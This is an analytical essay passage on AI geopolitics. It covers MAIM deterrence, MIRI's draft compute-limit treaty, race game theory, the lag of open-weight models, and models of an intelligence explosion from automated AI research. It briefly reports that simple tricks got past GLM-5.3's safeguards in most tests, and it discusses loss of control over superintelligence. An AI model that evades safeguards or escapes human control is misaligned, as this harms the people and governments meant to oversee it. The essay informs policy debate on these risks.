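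Delaney describes a trade-off that partly favors MAIM. A takeoff that is too fast would catch China unprepared, while one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage, so China would have less need to stop it. If takeoff lasts between months and years, the danger is real and China probably has time to notice. MAIM does not have to work in the slow case, so its supporters should worry about the fast one. Delaney would find a sudden jump surprising, given how steady progress has been, but accepts that a large breakthrough in algorithms could cause one. He also says many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence at all. A government that held that view could watch a recursion for months without seeing a reason to stop it.

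Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, states could use the inspections that MAIM calls for to enforce earlier lines with wider margins. This fallback is sensible, but it gives up much of what made full automation attractive as a line, because an earlier line would have to fall somewhere within AI-assisted research, where commercial and dangerous work look alike.

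Abecassis also finds the route to inspections circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but the threat depends on a line they cannot monitor without inspections. He thinks a state might have to get around this by threatening ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and other states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with spying and sabotage, which need nobody's consent, and gradually develop these into a system of verification. This avoids the circularity if spies can see enough to make the first threats believable. They don't need to see everything, because a wrongly suspected government has a reason to let inspectors in.

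### A recursion under supervision

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to delay recursion, not to forbid it permanently. They hope it will end in a slow recursion that several states supervise, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says that states would try to prevent a recursion unless it took place on terms like these, and that this would come "much later on". In Delaney's restatement of the recommendation, the United States and China should raise their capabilities together, slowly and safely, with the threat of sabotage still in force.

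So an unsupervised race would be forbidden, but not any particular level of capability. The same 10,000 AI researchers on the same chips would justify an attack if one country ran them alone at full speed, but might be acceptable if its rivals had inspectors in the building and a share in the results. Sharing is meant to remove the fear of domination, and slowness the fear that everyone loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk of losing control near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that states in a race would accept a risk above ten percent.

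This makes the vagueness of full automation less of a problem. Rivals can see whether and when a government turns inspectors away, without having to settle whether machines do 95 percent of the research or all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they say that a state that ignores demands for transparency, even after mild attacks, has confirmed its hostile intentions. But a company may refuse inspectors merely to protect trade secrets, and every leading laboratory currently works without foreign supervision. States would have to make inspection normal before rivals could infer anything from a refusal. They would also have to define "slow" with a number, which brings back the problem of choosing a cutoff when progress is gradual.

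Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a more recent proposal with the same aim. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown while several companies in several countries moved gradually towards superintelligence. That delay gives some idea of how long supervision might have to last.

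A jointly supervised recursion would have to satisfy more than two governments. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A recursion run by America and China with no Russian share would look to Moscow much like an American one. The supervisors would also have to guard against each other. Delaney argues that the arrangement's stability depends on verification, because any doubt about the others gives a state a reason to break away first. If the host country expelled the inspectors partway through, it would already have the fleet, the chips and the latest models, and could pull ahead just by speeding up.

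## The view that the line must be drawn earlier, at computing power

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line earlier only if full automation turned out to be too close to superintelligence. Abecassis would draw it earlier from the start, at chip-making or large datacenters, which a foreign government can monitor more easily than research ability. At the end of his essay for MIRI, he admits that the purpose of deterrence would then become holding off advanced AI altogether, "at the cost of delaying some other benefits of advanced AI".

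An attack on the chip supply would also set a project back further than an attack on a training run. In the ten-step example, an attack was worth making only if it delayed at least two steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a country that lost both its chips and the industry that makes them might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the attack would be very expensive, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the attacker's own economy needs them too. A threat to bear that expense while the danger was still years away would be hard to believe. Scher and colleagues, who all work at MIRI, instead propose setting the early line by treaty and reserving force for those who break it.

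### The draft treaty

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues limit computation because it is fairly easy to define and measure. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They count computation in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic, and measure clusters of chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

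| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training below these bans | More than 10²² operations | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training on a small scale | Less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
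| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore pass the lower limit of 10²² in secret but would struggle to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The ban is below what developers were already doing when MIRI wrote the draft. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could go on using those models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, is a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

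A numerical limit also removes the need to look for a hostile plan. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company that gradually moves past 10²⁴ while trying to win customers is in breach whatever it intended. The limit makes salami tactics harder too. A developer might still try them by buying many clusters of 15 chips, but the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one job.

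The compute limit is still arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for AI treaties, and the four that specify a limit above which training is banned outright set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and chose low ones because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. A government that enforced such a limit would act against a breach without knowing whether the model was a threat. That is easier to defend if the other side has agreed to the limit by treaty than if one state has announced it alone.

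### Why the limit extends to research

Limits on computation alone do not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It restricts work on better AI chips and on spreading training across many sites, which would help developers avoid monitored datacenters. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal.

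This brings back some of the vagueness that the limit on computation was meant to avoid. A better way to train a drug-discovery model may also be a better way to train a general one, and a technical body would have to decide which research "would materially advance toward ASI". Research also leaves weaker physical evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster that anyone could keep unmonitored. A secret project could therefore find ideas without a big cluster, but it would still need one to test the best of them, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into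 frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Scher and colleagues defend the treaty's breadth by arguing that progress would continue through whatever it left out. If states tracked only new chips, the existing ones could still train a dangerous model. If they relied on owners to volunteer their chips, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Waiting for clear evidence of danger would be even worse, since it may arrive only after someone has trained the model. A halt of a few years might also end before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

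The most important objection here is to waiting, because a trained model is much harder to contain than a training run. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and no one knows how they could prove to a rival that they had deleted every copy. A model that can do AI research can also look for better algorithms that make limits on computing power useless. States would then have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them.

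The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously speed up AI research very much. That is harder to say of existing models now, given Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. A treaty signed today might have to require checks on what the permitted models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

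### How a fixed limit decays

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would in three years take

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²²,

or 1/27 as many. The unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which needs two years to train that model now, could then do it in 27 days. After a little over four years the model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and nobody would have to report training it. The limit would still read 10²⁴, but a developer who obeyed it could build something far more capable than the treaty had allowed at the start.

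The decay may be faster. Estimates that Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the top of that range the same model would escape reporting in a little over a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A state planning for a steady decline would get little warning of such a jump.

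The draft treaty restricts research, which is supposed to slow this decay, and lets the treaty's officials lower the limits. But an emergency reduction lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it, so keeping pace with a threefold decay would require both governments to agree to a new reduction every year. Each reduction would also bring smaller sites under the ban, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100s.

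Growing stocks of chips also weaken a pause, even if algorithms don't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop at their current capabilities, one six months behind the other, while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips. That leaves the leader less time to respond, so preventing cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last 31.8 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the AI Futures Project proposes a much longer pause, of five years. The MIRI draft allows a cap on yearly chip production, which would slow this process.

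The same kinds of progress would gradually weaken MAIM, because sabotaging datacenters would not stop that progress. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, and they think escalation would become quite likely if rivals kept threatening each other as MAIM weakened. They still see some value in a temporary delay, because it leaves more time for safety research and negotiation. Their argument also applies to the line Abecassis first suggested, which covered chips and datacenters but not research. The MIRI draft addresses the argument only to the extent that governments can enforce a ban on research.

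### What an early line gives up

Drawing the line early gives up the free competition that MAIM allows in everything short of superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, the company with the good programming model could keep selling it, but neither it nor its competitors could train a much better one. Armies would have to accept checks on any datacenter with more than 16 H100s, though foreign inspectors would get less access to sensitive sites. Some uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, could get exemptions even from the ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would also forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. In return, members could buy and use AI chips that the treaty would deny to outsiders.

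Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They add that states cannot verify a halt, so each would suspect the other of secret work and carry on, and that states will break a treaty with no threat of force behind it. They have a voluntary halt in mind, whereas the MIRI draft provides for inspectors and would let members disrupt a project that broke the rules. This meets the objection about force and part of the one about verification. Armed forces would still want the abilities, however, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign.

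Whether either government should race depends on what it stands to gain. Many people see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* gives a version in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, argue that a race is more dangerous than this assumes and victory less valuable. They lower the payoffs to 1 each if both race and to 3 for racing alone. With those numbers, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race against one that races. The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing what the rival does.

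Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, at a cost *C* to both sides. Winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

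*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A similar calculation shows that a state should pause even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 8.9. Between the two figures, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to, and trust or inspection could decide the outcome.

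A large lead makes agreement harder. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, while the trailing state should race. A treaty would therefore need to offer the trailing state more than safety.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government has reached the threshold. They accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, and that a real contest would unfold over time, with more states and with choices between racing and pausing. This simplification is a serious limitation for gradual AI progress, because the model assumes that governments already know what counts as a pause. A state that pauses in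 the model can still win the contest safely, so its pause is closer to careful development than to the MIRI ban.

The result also depends on the size of the prize. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9, because a state that loses the race has less to fear from the winner.

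## The view that gradual progress leaves no decisive lead

Some writers expect the winner's advantage to stay small in reality as well as in a model. Rivals that remain a few months apart, or that need decades to put AI to use, would have little reason to sabotage each other. Nobody can say where a superintelligence bid begins, but that would then matter much less.

### Two countries a few months apart

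Wildeford and Delaney made this case in April 2025 to question the claim that superintelligence brings world domination. The claim requires a wide gap in power between the leading state and everyone else, and they give several reasons why that gap may never open. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, as it had since 2022, with the United States ahead and China "only about six months behind". They also think China could very likely steal a trained model if it wanted to. And a country that lagged in AI might still protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back after an attack.

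Only the first of these reasons depends on gradual progress. Theft could keep China close even after a jump, and a surviving nuclear arsenal would protect China even if it fell far behind. Wildeford and Delaney raise doubts about a decisive lead but do not predict parity. Later in the essay, they consider whether the United States should defy threats of sabotage to keep the chance of a decisive victory. They would have no reason to consider this if they were sure that neither side could win one.

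They also notice that a small gap, though it makes domination less likely, can mislead the country behind. China's leaders would struggle to judge when AI was about to become decisive, especially if their own programme was not far behind, and the United States might gain a decisive advantage because China failed to react.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and adoption, which puts the products to use. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and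 that the large effects come only as AI spreads through the economy, over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people to stay in control of AI far more advanced than today's. They present this as the median outcome and do not try to predict what would follow it.

If this view is right, a country's power will depend on how well its firms and armed forces use AI, and a few months' lead in developing it will add little. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electric light.

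Electricity is a convenient example for this view, though. Narayanan himself compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, which also took decades and left the industrial countries able to conquer much of the world. Slow change gives a rival time to respond, but Krainin showed with a model that a slow shift in power can still cause a war if it lasts long enough.

Narayanan has since attached a condition to the thesis. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced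 a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects. Their first test suggests that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

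The condition excludes the event that MAIM is meant to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja could agree with nearly everything Narayanan expects of ordinary AI, which they would not interfere with anyway. The two sides disagree about what full automation of AI research would do and how soon people outside the laboratory would feel its effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

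### How far behind the followers are

Considerable evidence supports the parity argument. Most of it compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison roughly indicates the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a given score and the release of an open-weight model with that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend.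 Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

Other general measures show a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, finds that they are about 4.4 months behind, but that their time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They may not catch up that soon, since following the frontier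 is usually easier than passing it.

Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry finds that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the low end of Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

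One such lead has already run out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic's researchers found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, add that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. Anthropic's lead was useful while it lasted, but because the company used it for defense, the episode is poor evidence about what a government could do with five months of attacks.

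Published scores may also understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, intentionally or not.

More seriously, all these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, while its Chinese competitor releases each model at once. A measured gap of three months is then really six. If both companies wait three months, the measured gap is correct, but outsiders do not know how long either waits. The unreleased models matter most for deterrence, because a company would automate its research with its best model,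 whether or not it sold that model.

Selling access to a leading model helps rivals stay close behind, because it lets them distill the model. They send it many questions, collect the answers and train their own models to produce similar ones. They get part of what the leader learned without repeating its experiments or stealing its weights. But rivals can only distill a model they can question. A company that wanted a decisive lead could reserve its best model for its own researchers and keep selling an older one. It would lose some revenue, but its rivals would be copying the older model while public rankings still showed them close behind.

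### What a three-month lead is worth

The earlier calculation of a tenfold recursion left the follower at the old pace. Suppose instead that the leader starts its recursion only three months ahead, and that the follower's research also runs ten times faster once it reaches the same point, three months later. By then the leader has moved on by

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of ordinary progress. A gap of that size today would separate the best models of December 2026 from those of mid-2024.

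Mozilla's figures can also be used to express a lead as a difference in time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months of ordinary progress, a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 2^(3/5.5), or about 1.5, times the follower's, and a 30-month lead makes it 2^(30/5.5), or about 44, times the follower's. When the leader's model can manage tasks that take a person 12 hours, the follower's can manage tasks that take about eight hours if it is three months behind, or about 16 minutes if it is 30 months behind.

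Yet the follower is still three months behind, so Raschka's method would give about the same lag in days before and after the acceleration. A steady lag in days is the main evidence for parity, but the gap in ability can grow tenfold while that lag stays the same. The gap can also grow without a sudden jump. If research sped up smoothly and the follower went through the same stages three months later, the gap would always equal the leader's last three months of progress, which would increase as research sped up.

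Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Wildeford and Delaney holds even if the follower automates its own research soon after the leader does. In an unsigned comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM concedes that two countries would have less reason to sabotage each other if both were highly confident of staying close in ability throughout. The commenter calls an attempt at recursion a bid for dominance because it could end that closeness.

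The reply depends on the speed of the leader's research and the length of the follower's delay, and a sceptic can dispute either estimate. The table gives the resulting gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Speed of the leader's research | Follower stays three months behind | Leaks keep the follower one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 2 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 10 |

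If slow experiments and scarce computing power limited the speedup to twofold instead of tenfold, a three-month lead would amount to six months of progress at the earlier pace. That is about the gap Wildeford and Delaney saw in 2025, which both countries tolerated.

Leaks help the follower at any pace of research, but they have to continue. If research runs ten times faster, a stolen model is the equivalent of ten months out of date after one month. The thief also needs enough chips to run as many copies as the leader does. Still, unlike other responses, theft narrows the gap without destroying anything, and the commenter counts it as a form of sabotage under MAIM for that reason. A government that could steal a rival's models every few weeks might never need to attack a datacenter.

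Even 30 months of extra progress would not by itself give a state power over anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that a very fast takeoff could give one state a decisive advantage, but they also report doubts. Brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production. James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

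The slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe favor the follower. If a missile defense took five years to build, a country three months behind in AI could have the same designs three months after construction began, and nearly five years to develop a countermeasure. To dominate, the leader would need something it could use before the follower caught up. Cyberattack is the most likely candidate, because software doesn't need a factory and followers are furthest behind in that field. AI that greatly sped up manufacturing would also give the follower less time to respond.

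Parity would also keep the peace only if both governments could see it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis.

A close race does not remove the other reason for sabotage, the fear that someone will lose control of a superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney share that fear. A government that took it seriously would want to stop a reckless project even if its own were only days behind. A project with only a three-month lead would also have little time to spend on safety before a rival overtook it.

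## Whether smooth automation produces a sudden acceleration

The value of a three-month lead depends on how much automation speeds up AI research. So far, AI has taken over research work a little at a time. If research speeds up just as gradually, a rival may never see a jump large enough to justify an attack. But gradual automation can also produce a late, sharp rise in the pace of research, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

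### Gradual and sudden takeoff

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The passage, which Toby Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives no timescale, and much of the later argument has been about how quickly the explosion would happen.

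Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long expected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming before the economy has changed much. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that developers would build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version would already be changing the world.

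Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, and the world economy now grows by roughly 3 percent, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. He is discussing a model by Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of automated AI research. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

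The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks. Davidson then forecast how much more computing power it would take to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. The inputs to such a model don't jump, but whether the pace of research does depends largely on the last few tasks.

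### The last tasks to be automated

Take a research project that needs 100 working days. AI takes over half the work and does it 100 times as fast, so that half shrinks from 50 days to half a day. People still need 50 days for the rest. The project now takes 50.5 days, and research has only about doubled in speed. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If *f* is the share of the work that AI does, and *s* is how many times faster it does that share,

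speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *s* at 100, the results are:

| Share of the work that AI does | Days for a 100-day project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 |

Most of the speedup comes when the last of the work is automated. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work every year, research would be about five times as fast as before in the eighth year, nine times in the ninth and 100 times in the tenth. Faster machines would not make the speedup come much sooner, because while people still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast machines can make research only ten times as fast.

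But the rise is this sharp only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If the share left to people halved every year, the speedup would be about 2, 4, 7, 14 and 24 times in the first five years, then level off as it approached 100. Research would still become much faster, but no single year would stand out.

Interviews with AI researchers give some reason to expect the last tasks to be hard to automate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter. Another, at a leading AI company, rejected the all-or-nothing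 picture and called the change "much more gradual". But a professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". The last tasks may be difficult, but a company would gain more from automating them than it gained from automating all the earlier ones.

The speedup could be higher than Amdahl's law implies if a laboratory moves the people freed by automation to the remaining tasks, or chooses methods that need fewer of the slow tasks. It could be lower because checking the AI's work adds new tasks.

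If researchers spend 5 percent of a project waiting for experiments to run, and nothing can shorten the wait, then automation that makes everything else 100 times as fast makes the whole project only 17 times as fast. The tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues assume would correspond to a wait of about 9 percent of the project.

The formula also describes one moment. Faster research produces better AI, which can then do more of the work and do it faster.

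### Whether each round speeds up the next

Davidson and several co-authors have modeled this feedback. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

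When AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research workforce. If *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work and has twice as many workers, so it takes as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows by more than the work needed, so each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

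In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated the balance from history, using the number of human researchers to measure effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

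Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turn these estimates into a timetable. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the average of the central estimates, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Software quality, measured by how efficiently developers can train a model, now doubles about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would therefore take

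4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today. But if *r* were 0.73 and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years.

Historical estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Developers used far more computing power each year while they were improving their algorithms, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra computing power, and *r* would be lower without that contribution. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill estimate the number of researchers from the author lists of published papers, and the result depends on which neighboring fields they include. These problems support the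 conclusion in the title of their article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

If each doubling took 76 percent as long as the last, developers would complete infinitely many of them in under 19 months. The equation must fail before then, and Ord thinks the most likely reason is the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. He proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if this interval shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each successor improves on the last.

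A training run can take three months or more. Developers can go faster by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress they can make that way. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened each round of development, then settle at a faster but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. In that case, the sharp acceleration would be temporary.

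Adding researchers may also stop speeding up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before looking for the next. A million AI researchers would likewise have to finish some steps of each experiment before starting others, and they would have to divide up the work without repeating one another.

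If methods for working in parallel improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or research settles at a higher rate of growth. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time gain. Hardly anyone has studied how much parallel work AI research can absorb. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see at what size they begin to duplicate one another's work.

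### Whether computing power caps the process

AI research needs chips as well as people or AI agents, because researchers test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every chip is already busy, adding a million researchers will mostly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

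How serious this is depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question, and Chan and colleagues interpret that study's limited data to mean that if experiments do have to grow, software alone could not produce an explosion. Better algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves. They let a laboratory run an experiment on fewer chips, but they also let it train a more powerful model on the chips it has, and realistic tests of ideas for that model have to be larger.

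However, experiments may not have to grow. Developers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Scher's finding that many innovations came from small clusters also suggests that experiments could stay small.

A related objection is that some algorithms help only when there is a lot of computing power to use them on. The transformer brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which a model's capability is

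*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated laboratory in this position could make brilliant discoveries for years and have no use for them until it got more chips.

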